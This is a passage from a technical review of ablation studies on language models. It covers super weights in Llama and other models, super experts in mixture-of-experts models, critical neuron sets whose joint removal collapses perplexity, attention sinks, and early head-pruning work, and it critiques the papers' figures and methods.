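Yu and colleagues look for this pattern by running the model once on a single prompt and recording the largest values that enter and leave the down-projection in each layer. Llama-7B has a spike in both at layer 2, which is the third layer because numbering starts at zero. The input spike is at neuron 7003, which gives the weight's column, and the output spike is at channel 3968, which gives its row, so the super weight is the entry [3968, 7003]. (A figure caption in the paper swaps row and column, but the matrix has only 4,096 rows,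 so 7003 must be the column.) They then zero the weight and repeat the search until the large activations have mostly disappeared.

One prompt is usually enough to find candidate super weights because a massive activation appears at the first token of almost any text. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in OLMo-1B with 1,000 passages from WikiText-2. Nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage, and four more did so in at least half of them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. A weight that reliably produces spikes is a candidate, but zeroing it is the only way to test whether the model depends on it.

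### What Llama-7B loses with its super weight

Yu and colleagues found that zeroing the super weight raised Llama-7B's perplexity more than 200-fold and lowered its average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights lowered average accuracy only to 69.2%. The worst result was on LAMBADA, which requires the model to supply the last word of a passage instead of choosing among options. Accuracy there fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

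Removing the super weight shifts probability towards stop-words, the very common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold, and that of a comma rose tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B shifted in the same direction.

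Apple, where most of the team worked, concludes in its summary of the paper that super weights play a critical role in choosing meaningful words. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise in stop-words could reflect general damage rather than the loss of a specific function. Any model that can no longer use the context would do best to guess the most common tokens.

To test whether the super weight matters only because of the massive activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the original activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the loss. That figure is probably too high, because the HellaSwag and Winogrande scores match the intact model's to two decimal places while the other five stay far below, which looks like a copying error. On those five tests, the recovery is 31%.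 Perplexity fell only from 1,211 to 721, so Δ went from 2.33 to 2.10 and the ablation remained catastrophic.

They infer that the weight must also matter at other tokens, since it feeds channel 3968 at every position. Llama-2-7B, however, has massive activations at the first period or newline as well as at the first token. If Llama-7B does too, restoring a single activation would leave the others damaged, which could also explain the result.

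Making the super weight larger has little effect. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3 in four models, and the best factor raised average accuracy by 0.04 to 0.39 percentage points. They chose that factor using the same tests, so gains this small may be due to chance.

Compression methods protected super weights before anyone had identified them. AWQ, a method for storing weights with fewer bits, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12 before rounding, which reduces its relative error. SqueezeLLM stores the top 0.05% of outlier weights at higher precision, and Yu and colleagues found that this set always includes the super weights.

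### What the number of super weights means

Yu and colleagues published coordinates for nine models.

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Rows (channels) | Columns (neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3, 10 | 5633 | 12817, 17439, 14386 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
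| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808, 2723 |

The number of super weights does not consistently increase with model size. It increases across the first three rows, but both Llama-2 models have one super weight, and Phi-3-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, has the most.

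A model can have several super weights without any of them being a backup for the others. Within each model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights lie in one row, so they feed the same channel. Phi-3-mini's six super weights connect two neurons to the same three channels. Together, a model's super weights produce a few massive activations, and the model may need all of their contributions. If the weights were redundant, the model would survive the loss of any one of them. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of OLMo-7B's four super weights, the model collapsed, so the remaining two could not replace them. Measuring redundancy properly would require removing each weight alone and then in every combination.

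The count also depends on the search method. Yu and colleagues stop when the large activations are "greatly suppressed", a subjective criterion that does not refer to damage. They list one super weight for Llama-2-7B, at [2533, 7890]. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* lists the same weight and a second, at [1415, 7890], for LLaVA-V1.5-7B, an image and text model built on Llama-2-7B. Rows 1415 and 2533 correspond to the two channels where Llama-2-7B has its massive activations, so the longer list seems more complete.

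Because the search uses absolute values, it cannot distinguish a weight that builds up a massive activation from one that cancels it near the end of the model. OLMo-7B's super weight in layer 24 of 32 could be either.

The lists also omit some weights that matter to the activations. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) approximated the matrix that holds Llama-2-7B's super weight by keeping only its strongest patterns. They needed at least 1,500 of its 4,096 patterns to recover the super weight's value, and nearly all of them to recover a wider set of weights important to the output. They conclude that restoring the super weight is necessary but not sufficient for restoring the activations.

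Fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Llama-2-7B as in its chat version, and at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B as in its instruction-tuned version.

### The 2026 replication

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment on ten models. Five collapsed.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Δ | ARC-Easy accuracy |
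|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 3.56 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 3.64 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 2.57 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | – | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | – | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The OLMo models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so after the removal they predict about as badly as uniform guessing. The Mistral result is the clearest confirmation that removing one weight can be catastrophic, because it involves no other weight.

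The sources of some coordinates are unclear. Subramanian and colleagues credit those for Llama-3-8B to Yu and colleagues, but that model is in neither the original paper's table nor the one on Apple's website. The collapse is good evidence that Llama-3-8B depends on some set of three weights, but the published tables can't be used to confirm which three. For the OLMo models, Subramanian and colleagues describe a search by size in their methods section but credit the coordinates to Yu and colleagues in their results table. This discrepancy does not affect the finding that the models collapsed.

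Zeroing two weights had no measurable effect on the other five models: Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, was 11.96 before and after. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

That conclusion does not follow, because Subramanian and colleagues chose these weights by size, not by activation spikes. A large weight contributes little if its neuron is rarely active, and Llama-7B has harmless weights larger than its super weight. They note that the largest weights they zeroed in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and that searching by activation spikes might find weights that searching by size misses.

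At least one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, clearly has weights that it cannot function without. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a search by spikes found four of them in the down-projection of layer 1. All four are in column 1417, which Mao and colleagues identified as the source of this model's massive activations. With these weights zeroed, the model answered a simple equation with an endless string of repeated syllables. The paper gives sample outputs but no perplexity, so the size of the damage is uncertain. Whether the other four models have such weights remains unknown.

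### Super experts

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* examines which experts produce the massive activations. The researchers recorded the largest output of each expert's down-projection. They call an expert a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and its largest output is above both the 99.5th percentile for the whole model and a tenth of the overall maximum.

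Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are super experts. Layers 1, 2 and 3 have one each, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. Their largest outputs, from highest to lowest, were 744, 540 and 430, while the next largest in the model was 63.5. The first expert starts the massive activation and the other two add to it. Removing all three eliminated the model's massive activations. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, gives these three exceptionally high scores only for the first token. The same three are super experts in the base model and in three later versions.

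The damage depends greatly on the metric. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH-500 for DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K for the other models).

| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity | Δ | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 0.84 | 89.6% → 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 0.23 | 37.8% → 9.8% |
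| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 0.21 | 57.3% → 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 0.19 | 97.6% → 4.0% |

None of these removals is catastrophic by the tenfold standard. Removing the same number of random experts changed perplexity by at most 0.03, so the super experts still have an unusually large effect. But removing them raises perplexity in DeepSeek-R1 far less than removing one weight does in Llama-7B.

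A threshold based on perplexity can miss damage that makes a model useless for long answers. Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The same removal reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 1.4% in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. Perplexity probably misses this damage because it is measured by testing each prediction on a correct text. When a model writes its own text, every mistake becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so mistakes can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

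An expert can produce large outputs without being important. Some experts in the last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce extreme values, but removing three of them changed perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. These experts act after the massive activations have had their effect.

How often the router uses an expert is an even worse guide. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's super experts receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of tokens, so removing the least-used experts could easily remove them. They adapted the model with learned prompts to label online comments, then removed the least-used half of the experts in every layer. In two of the adapted versions, this made every answer unreadable. When they kept the three super experts and removed three others in their place, the scores returned to 0.803 and 0.768,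 compared with 0.816 and 0.805 for the intact versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Single weights inside experts

A whole expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has several million weights, but most of the harm from removing it comes from very few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* lists one super weight in each of the three super experts, and all three weights feed channel 940. With these weights set to zero, the model began to solve an equation and then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" over and over.

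In a study for the company Ceramic, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found super weights in the same three experts. Wesel applied Yu and colleagues' search to every expert in four mixture-of-experts models. An expert had a candidate super weight if both the input and the output of its down-projection contained a value above 50. All four models had candidates, but zeroing them made only the Qwen3 model incoherent. Some candidates depended on the prompt, appearing with the original demonstration prompt but disappearing in an average over 100 varied prompts.

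Wesel writes that removing a single weight is enough to break Qwen3, but the published examples show the model with all three of its super weights removed. Neither study establishes that removing only one would break the model. The null results for the other three models are also limited, because after Wesel removed the candidate weights, spikes remained at the input or the output of some down-projections, though never at both. Those spikes may come from somewhere this search cannot detect.

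To explain why only Qwen3 was vulnerable, Wesel points to load balancing, a training penalty that discourages the router from overusing some experts. Most developers compute this penalty on small batches of text, but Qwen's developers computed it over the much larger global batch, which lets experts specialise more. Wesel suggests that this specialisation makes individual weights indispensable. The hypothesis is untested, and Wesel notes that testing it would require expensive training runs. Wesel also suggests that a different optimiser may explain why Moonlight, one of the other models, was not vulnerable.

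There are reasons to doubt the hypothesis. DeepSeek and Mixtral models also have super experts, so concentration on a few experts is not unique to Qwen. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. The first token is one of perhaps thousands in a text, so sending it to the same expert every time barely changes that expert's load, and a balancing penalty of either kind would do little to prevent it.

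The two studies disagree about how the damaged Qwen3 model ends its answers. Wesel found that at normal settings it often stopped immediately, because the probability of the token that ends a message had risen by 16 percentage points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the model's text runs on to the length limit, and proposes that super experts help a model recognise where to stop. The paper's evidence comes from applying a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, to layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely tied to the super weights' neuron were active at the end-of-text token. But that token might have massive activations of its own, in which case any feature tied to this neuron would be active there. Given Wesel's contrary result, the proposal is weak.

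### Do super weights act through attention sinks?

Massive activations normally give the first token the constant key that makes it a sink, so removing a super weight should weaken the sink. Yu and colleagues expected this, but when they compared attention patterns with and without super weights, the sinks persisted while the model's quality collapsed. In the studies of Qwen3, the sinks did weaken. Removing the three super experts cut attention to the first token by around 90% or more in most layers, and Wesel saw it fall after removing only the super weights.

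The results may differ because the removals left different amounts of the massive activation in place. Removing all the super experts eliminated it in Qwen3, whereas a quarter of it remained in Llama-7B. That remainder matters because RMSNorm removes differences in overall magnitude, so the effect depends on how much the vector's direction changes. If a first token has values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two channels, as in Llama-2-7B, and the larger one falls by 75% to 650, both are still far larger than the rest, and the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is about 0.8. The token's key would then change only moderately, and many heads might still use it as a sink. This would explain why the sinks persisted, but not why Llama-7B failed so badly with them in place. The altered value vector at the sink, or the weight's effect at other tokens, could be responsible.

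Aleksandrov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the massive activation produces the sink in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they removed only one channel of expert 68's output at the first three positions of each text, the sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 onwards. A random change of the same size had much less effect.

They also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI in which every head has a learned sink logit, an extra term in the softmax that belongs to no token and can absorb surplus attention. The model has two super experts, with outputs of about 43,000 and 53,000, far larger than any in Qwen3. On the comment-labelling task, removing them did not hurt the unadapted model, whose score rose from 0.631 to 0.660. Removing Qwen3's super experts lowered the unadapted model's score from 0.466 to 0.328, the score for giving no labels at all.

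The difference fits the idea that super experts matter because attention heads need a sink. In gpt-oss-20b's full-attention layers, the first token's share of attention fell from 12.5% to 1.1% after the removal, and the learned sink took up nearly half of that loss. In Qwen3, almost all of the attention that had gone to the sink moved to the rest of the text. But the two models differ in many other ways, and one labelling task cannot show that gpt-oss-20b would write long texts as well as before.

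A comparison within Qwen3 avoids the first of these problems. Aleksandrov and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a prefix, a set of extra keys and values for every layer, on the labelling task. With one such prefix, the super experts' outputs fell from hundreds to below 1, and the model had neither a massive activation nor a sink on that task. Removing the super experts then lowered its score only from 0.807 to 0.803. Two other training runs with the same settings kept all three super experts active, so training does not reliably produce this result. The prefix that did suppress them also made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.97 to 275.

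## Neurons and channels that are fatal to remove only together

When two components perform the same function, an experimenter who removes them one at a time can miss that the model needs that function, and has to remove both together to see it.

A simple way to measure this effect is to subtract the sum of the single scores from the joint score:

$$E(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \Delta(\{i\})$$

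Here $S$ is the set of removed components. Because Δ is proportional to the added loss, $E$ is zero when each removal adds the same loss whether or not the others are gone. When removing the components together adds more loss than the sum of their separate removals, $E$ is positive and the damage is superadditive. If two interchangeable neurons score 0.01 each and 3 together, $E$ is 2.98. If a function depends on both neurons, each scores 3 alone and the pair also scores 3, so $E$ is −3.

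The model may survive single removals because the remaining components already perform the same function (redundancy) or because they change their output after the damage (self-repair), and a positive $E$ does not show which.

### Every subset of four neurons in two Llama models

Qin and colleagues found a critical set of four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and another in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They zeroed every subset of each set and measured perplexity on WikiText-103.

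| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, the four single Δs add up to 0.04 and the joint Δ is 4.95, so $E$ is 4.91. In the 3B model, $E$ is 4.44. With all four neurons removed, the 1B model predicts worse than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

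In the 1B model, the damage starts to compound before all four neurons are removed. The worst group of three has a Δ of 0.14, about four times the sum of its single scores. The model still writes nearly normal text with any one of the four in place. By contrast, zeroing Llama-7B's single super weight is already catastrophic.

### How the search works

Testing all combinations is impossible. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and 2,048 channels, so its down-projections have 32,768 outputs, which form about 5 × 10¹⁶ sets of four. Qin and colleagues therefore rank the neurons first and test only sets taken from the top of the ranking:

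1. Run the model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and record every neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the input embeddings and record the activations again. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Score each neuron by the average absolute difference between its normal and noisy activations, and sort the neurons by score.
4. Zero the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. Stop when Δ on the passage reaches 1.

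The result hardly depends on which text is used, unless the text is very short. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search returned the same three neurons with 16 texts in five languages. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the search stopped after 7 neurons with texts of ten tokens or more, but after 10 to 39 with shorter ones.

In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by the size of their activations or gradients. These two rankings were much worse at finding critical neurons, since masking as many as 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly.

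### Set sizes in 21 models

The search found a critical neuron set in all 21 models. The sizes vary widely within Qwen2.5, the family with the most models.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Neurons masked | Perplexity | Δ | Masked per 100 million neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3 | 18.18 → 1,760,000 | 4.99 | 5.90 |
| 1.5B | 11 | 12.37 → 401 | 1.51 | 10.19 |
| 3B | 5 | 11.24 → 3,340 | 2.47 | 2.89 |
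| 7B | 10 | 9.75 → 96,400 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| 14B | 4 | 7.69 → 2,390 | 2.49 | 1.13 |
| 32B | 45 | 7.40 → 101 | 1.14 | 5.80 |
| 72B | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

In the Llama-3 family, the sets have 4 neurons at 1B, 4 at 3B, 5 at 8B and 7 at 70B. They have 13 in each of the two Phi-3 models and 3 in Gemma-7B.

Large models look far more fragile than small ones in the last column mainly because they have more neurons. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both have three neurons masked, but the rate falls 23-fold between them. In Llama-3, the number of masked neurons rises with size while the rate falls.

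Most of the neurons are in the down-projections of the first or last few layers. In the three small models that Qin and colleagues checked, perplexity after masking was the same at 16, 32 and 64 bits, so numerical overflow does not explain the collapses.

After masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Scores fell below chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro because the models had to write their answers in a set format, and a model that outputs only backslashes never does so. The zeros confirm that the models could no longer write, but they don't show what knowledge remained.

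#### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not eliminate the dependence on these neurons. Removing the three neurons identified in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also ruined the base model, raising its perplexity from 5.50 to 51,351. Removing the seven from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised the perplexity of Llama-3-70B from 4.35 to 33 million and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 4.25 to 21 million.

Common ancestry better explains why the same neurons matter in related models than the view of Qin and colleagues, who call the dependence a fundamental property of the architecture. McClendon and colleagues showed that the random seed determines which channels become massive in Pythia-410M. If critical neurons write to such channels, their positions are also set by chance during training, and later versions of the model inherit them.

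#### Other components

Qin and colleagues also masked neurons outside the down-projections, which in some cases caused severe damage, although they report only mild damage. Masking the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the gate and up projections raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 17.9 to 307 in Llama-3.2-1B. The Δs are 1.57 and 1.23, both above the paper's own threshold for collapse.

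Two problems weaken the random controls. Masking 1,000 random neurons in the up projection of Llama-3.2-1B gave an average perplexity of 113 with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws, so a few draws must have done far more damage than the rest. For the gate projection, the paper's table of random results repeats the numbers from its table of top-ranked neurons, presumably because of a copying error.

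Attention neurons mattered less in the Llama models. Masking the top 1,000 raised perplexity from 13.5 to 14.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, but from 18.2 to 109 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the smallest known catastrophic sets are in the down-projections.

### What the paper counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues write that they disabled three of "over 1.1 billion neurons" in Qwen2.5-72B, but the model has far fewer. Each of its 80 layers has seven projection matrices (query, key, value, attention output, and the MLP's gate, up and down projections), which together have 85,760 outputs per layer and about 6.9 million across the model. The stated count is about 160 times larger.

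The published rates suggest where the larger number comes from. For all seven Qwen2.5 models, the rate matches the following denominator to two decimal places:

$$N = 115 \times \text{layers} \times (4d + 3m + 2k)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream, $m$ the number of MLP neurons per layer, and $k$ the combined width of a layer's keys. For the 72B model this gives 115 × 80 × 123,520 ≈ 1.14 billion. The bracket covers the seven projections and two other vectors, perhaps the outputs of the Swish function and the whole MLP block.

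The factor of 115 is most plausibly the number of token positions, which would mean the count treats one unit at 115 tokens as 115 neurons. This inference conflicts with the paper's description of its standard text as 30 tokens long. The formal definition gives each neuron a layer and an index but no token position, which implies that masking applies at every token.

In the slides for their conference talk, Qin and colleagues add to the confusion by describing the masked neurons as about 10⁻⁸ of the model's parameters, but 3 out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The 72B model has 655,360 down-projection outputs, so three of them are about one in 220,000. That share is still tiny, but it is more than a thousand times larger than the published rate.

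### Do critical neurons write the massive activations?

Qin and colleagues leave the connection with attention sinks to future work. The best clue comes from an independent study of two models that process both images and text, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2025). In that study, masking four down-projection neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B raised perplexity on image descriptions by a factor of 3,600 to 8,200. The same four neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to pencil boxes, while masking four random neurons had a negligible effect. Damaging the vision components was much less harmful. Even masking 61% to 97% of the projector that connects images to the language model raised perplexity at most fivefold.

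Two of the four neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, counting from zero. LLaVA's language model derives from Llama-2-7B, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP blocks in these same two layers write and cancel the massive activations. Llama-2-7B has massive activations in two channels, so the four neurons are very probably the two blocks' outputs to those channels. Comparing channel numbers would confirm whether they are.

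In a separate search, Lu and colleagues found that masking five gate-projection neurons together was enough to break the model. Three of the five were in layer 1. Masking a neuron's gate projection silences the neuron, because its output is the product of its gate and up-projection values, and the gate value becomes zero. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a likely member of this group, neuron 7890 in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. It has unusually large weights in both the gate and up projections, responds strongly only to the first token, and has down-projection weights close to zero except in a few channels, including 2533.

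#### Why the ranking would find them

The noise score favours neurons with very large outputs because it measures absolute change. An output that falls from 300 to 0 under noise scores 300, while one that flips from 1 to −1 scores 2. Massive activations also occur at the first token of almost any text, which would explain why the search keeps finding the same neurons.

This may also explain why the sets cluster in the first and last layers. The early blocks that write massive activations and the late blocks that cancel them both have very large outputs, so a ranking based on size would put both near the top even if only the early ones mattered. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the massive activations where they first appear was enough to ruin the model, so LLaVA's fatal set may not need its two layer-30 neurons.

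#### Scaling the neurons instead of removing them

In two related 70B models, Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by a constant, which is more informative than only zeroing them.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
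| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the activation's sign does far less damage than zeroing it, even though reversal moves it twice as far from its normal value. This fits the massive-activation account. RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square, which doesn't depend on sign, so a reversed massive activation still shrinks the sink token's other activations.

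The collapse at 0.3 is harder to explain, because an activation of 2,600 would still be 780, easily enough to dominate the token. Perhaps an early block's output triggers the next block, so weakening the first could stop the second from responding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identify two successive MLP blocks that write massive activations in Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't report which blocks do so in these 70B models.

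#### Evidence that fits less well

If critical neurons are those with the largest outputs, ranking by activation size should have found them in the 70B models. Lu and colleagues found LLaVA's four neurons this way. The results may differ because of how each method averages over tokens, since averaging dilutes a value that is huge at the first token and small elsewhere.

Another problem is that neuron 1417 in layer 1 of Llama-3.2-1B produces almost all of the model's massive activations, yet masking the ten top-ranked neurons in the gate and up projections raised perplexity only to 73.6. Either the ranking left out neuron 1417, or losing it does less damage than losing the four down-projection outputs.

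Qin and colleagues also report that masking changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer. These values can't be the root-mean-square of the residual stream, which must change at least slightly when the output changes so much. They may be the learned gains, which masking never alters. The result therefore provides no evidence about massive activations.

### Why the last removal does most of the damage

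RMSNorm could produce the pattern in the subset experiments. Suppose a sink token has 2,048 channels, with massive activations of 1,000 in four of them and values around 0.2 in the rest. The table shows how normalisation changes the token, leaving out the learned gains.

| Massive activations left | Root-mean-square | An entry of 0.2 after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.005 |
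| 2 | 31 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first three removals together double the size of the ordinary entries, and the last one makes them about 110 times larger. One remaining massive activation is enough to keep the token's content small. For the model to keep working, its heads must also still detect the sink from whichever channel is left, and this calculation does not cover that requirement.

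Qin and colleagues interpret the sudden collapse as a "phase transition" and think the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. In that case, losing one neuron would disable the rest, but in both Llama-3.2 models the loss of any single neuron is harmless. The subset results suggest that the neurons are more like substitutes for one another.

These models do collapse when certain neurons are removed together. Removing three neurons from Llama-3.2-1B raises the loss by at most 0.33 nats, while removing four raises it by 11.4. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the same set of three neurons meets every threshold from 0.8 to 3.

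Qwen2.5-32B is an exception to the claim that all models collapse suddenly, since even 1,000 removals did not raise its perplexity a hundredfold. Lu and colleagues also report sudden collapses, but their criterion compares perplexity with its value at the previous step, so a model whose perplexity rose slowly would never count as collapsed, however high it got.

### What a greedy search can miss

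The search fixes the ranking at the start and tests only the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on. It therefore returns the rank of the last neuron needed to pass the threshold. The set can include harmless neurons that ranked higher, so it may not be the smallest catastrophic set.

The two 70B Llama models are probably an example. DeepSeek made its distilled model by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and fine-tuning seems to leave critical neurons in place, but the search found three neurons for the distilled model and seven for the original. If the same three are enough in both, the larger set includes four unnecessary neurons.

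For the two Llama-3.2 models, the subset experiments show that every neuron in the set is necessary, since removing any group of only three doesn't cause a collapse. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method finds the minimal set, but a smaller set of other neurons could still exist.

A poor ranking can also make a fragile model look robust. Lu and colleagues had to mask between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection neurons to collapse InstructBLIP, their other model, and they describe it as more robust than LLaVA. InstructBLIP came out in May 2023, before Llama 2, so its Vicuna language model must derive from the original Llama-7B. That model has a super weight in layer 2 that feeds channel 3968, and fine-tuning does not seem to move super weights. Masking only the layer 2 down-projection output for channel 3968 should therefore be enough to ruin InstructBLIP, because it would remove the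 super weight's contribution.

The ranking probably missed it because of the gradient. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied activation size by the gradient of the loss. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and small changes to critical neurons can have almost no effect. For example, reducing the critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B to 0.8 of their normal value did not raise perplexity. The product can therefore be small for a neuron whose complete removal is fatal. This may also be why gradient ranking failed in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that removing their sets is enough to cause collapse, but that the sets may not be minimal.

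Greedy searches also rely on damage growing as more components are removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes a counterexample in small trained networks with two ways of reading their input. Removing one set of components made a network always use one reading, but removing additional components along with that set made it always use the other. The perplexity experiments have not shown such a reversal, but a search that stops at the first collapse would not detect one.

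### Redundant sink channels in Pythia-410M

McClendon and colleagues tested redundancy in a different model, Pythia-410M, and measured attention instead of perplexity. They used the checkpoint from step 16,000 of 143,000 and chose channels 357, 130 and 966, which are the largest at the sink token by the end of training. They zeroed these channels in the embedding and after every layer, then measured the average share of later tokens' attention that went to the first token.

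Removing any one of the three channels lowered that share by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random channels had almost no effect. McClendon and colleagues conclude that the channels support the sink redundantly.

The excess is about 0.05, measured in attention share, so it can't be compared directly with the $E$ of 4.91 for Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment doesn't show that removing the three channels would be catastrophic, and it used only one text of 256 tokens.

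The joint effect may have been modest because the experiment was run at step 16,000, when the three channels accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length. Removing them would leave its root-mean-square at √0.45, or 67%, of its former value. By the end of training they accounted for 99%, and removing them would leave only 10%. Removing just one could still be fairly harmless at that point, since the root-mean-square would stay at about 82% if the three were equally large. The same experiment on the final checkpoint should therefore show a much larger gap between single and joint removal.

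## Single attention heads compared with MLP blocks

No published experiment appears to show that removing a single attention head raises perplexity on ordinary text tenfold. Removing one head can still ruin a model's performance on a particular task, and in some models derived from Qwen2.5, removing an early head may nearly destroy performance on every task.

Heads are less likely than MLP blocks to produce extreme values. A head returns a weighted average of value vectors, each a linear function of the head's normalised input, so its output grows at most in proportion to that input. The output of a gated MLP can grow with the square of its input, as it does in the blocks that write massive activations.

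### Early pruning studies

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in trained models and found that most contributed little. They also kept only the best head in one layer at a time. In BERT, a text-classification model, this lowered accuracy on a sentence-pair test by less than one percentage point, whichever layer they reduced. In a translation model, it lowered BLEU, a translation score out of 100, by at most 2.75 points in 17 of 18 attention blocks. In the remaining block, the last of those that connect the translation to the source sentence, it lowered BLEU by 18.89 points.

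Voita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to Kadem and Zheng, Voita's team gave each head a learnable mask and penalised the model for keeping heads, to identify removable heads during training. Both studies measured task scores in older kinds of transformer, so their results may not apply to today's decoder models.

### Effects on ordinary text

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, removed single heads in five layers of GPT-2 small, 60 heads in all, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

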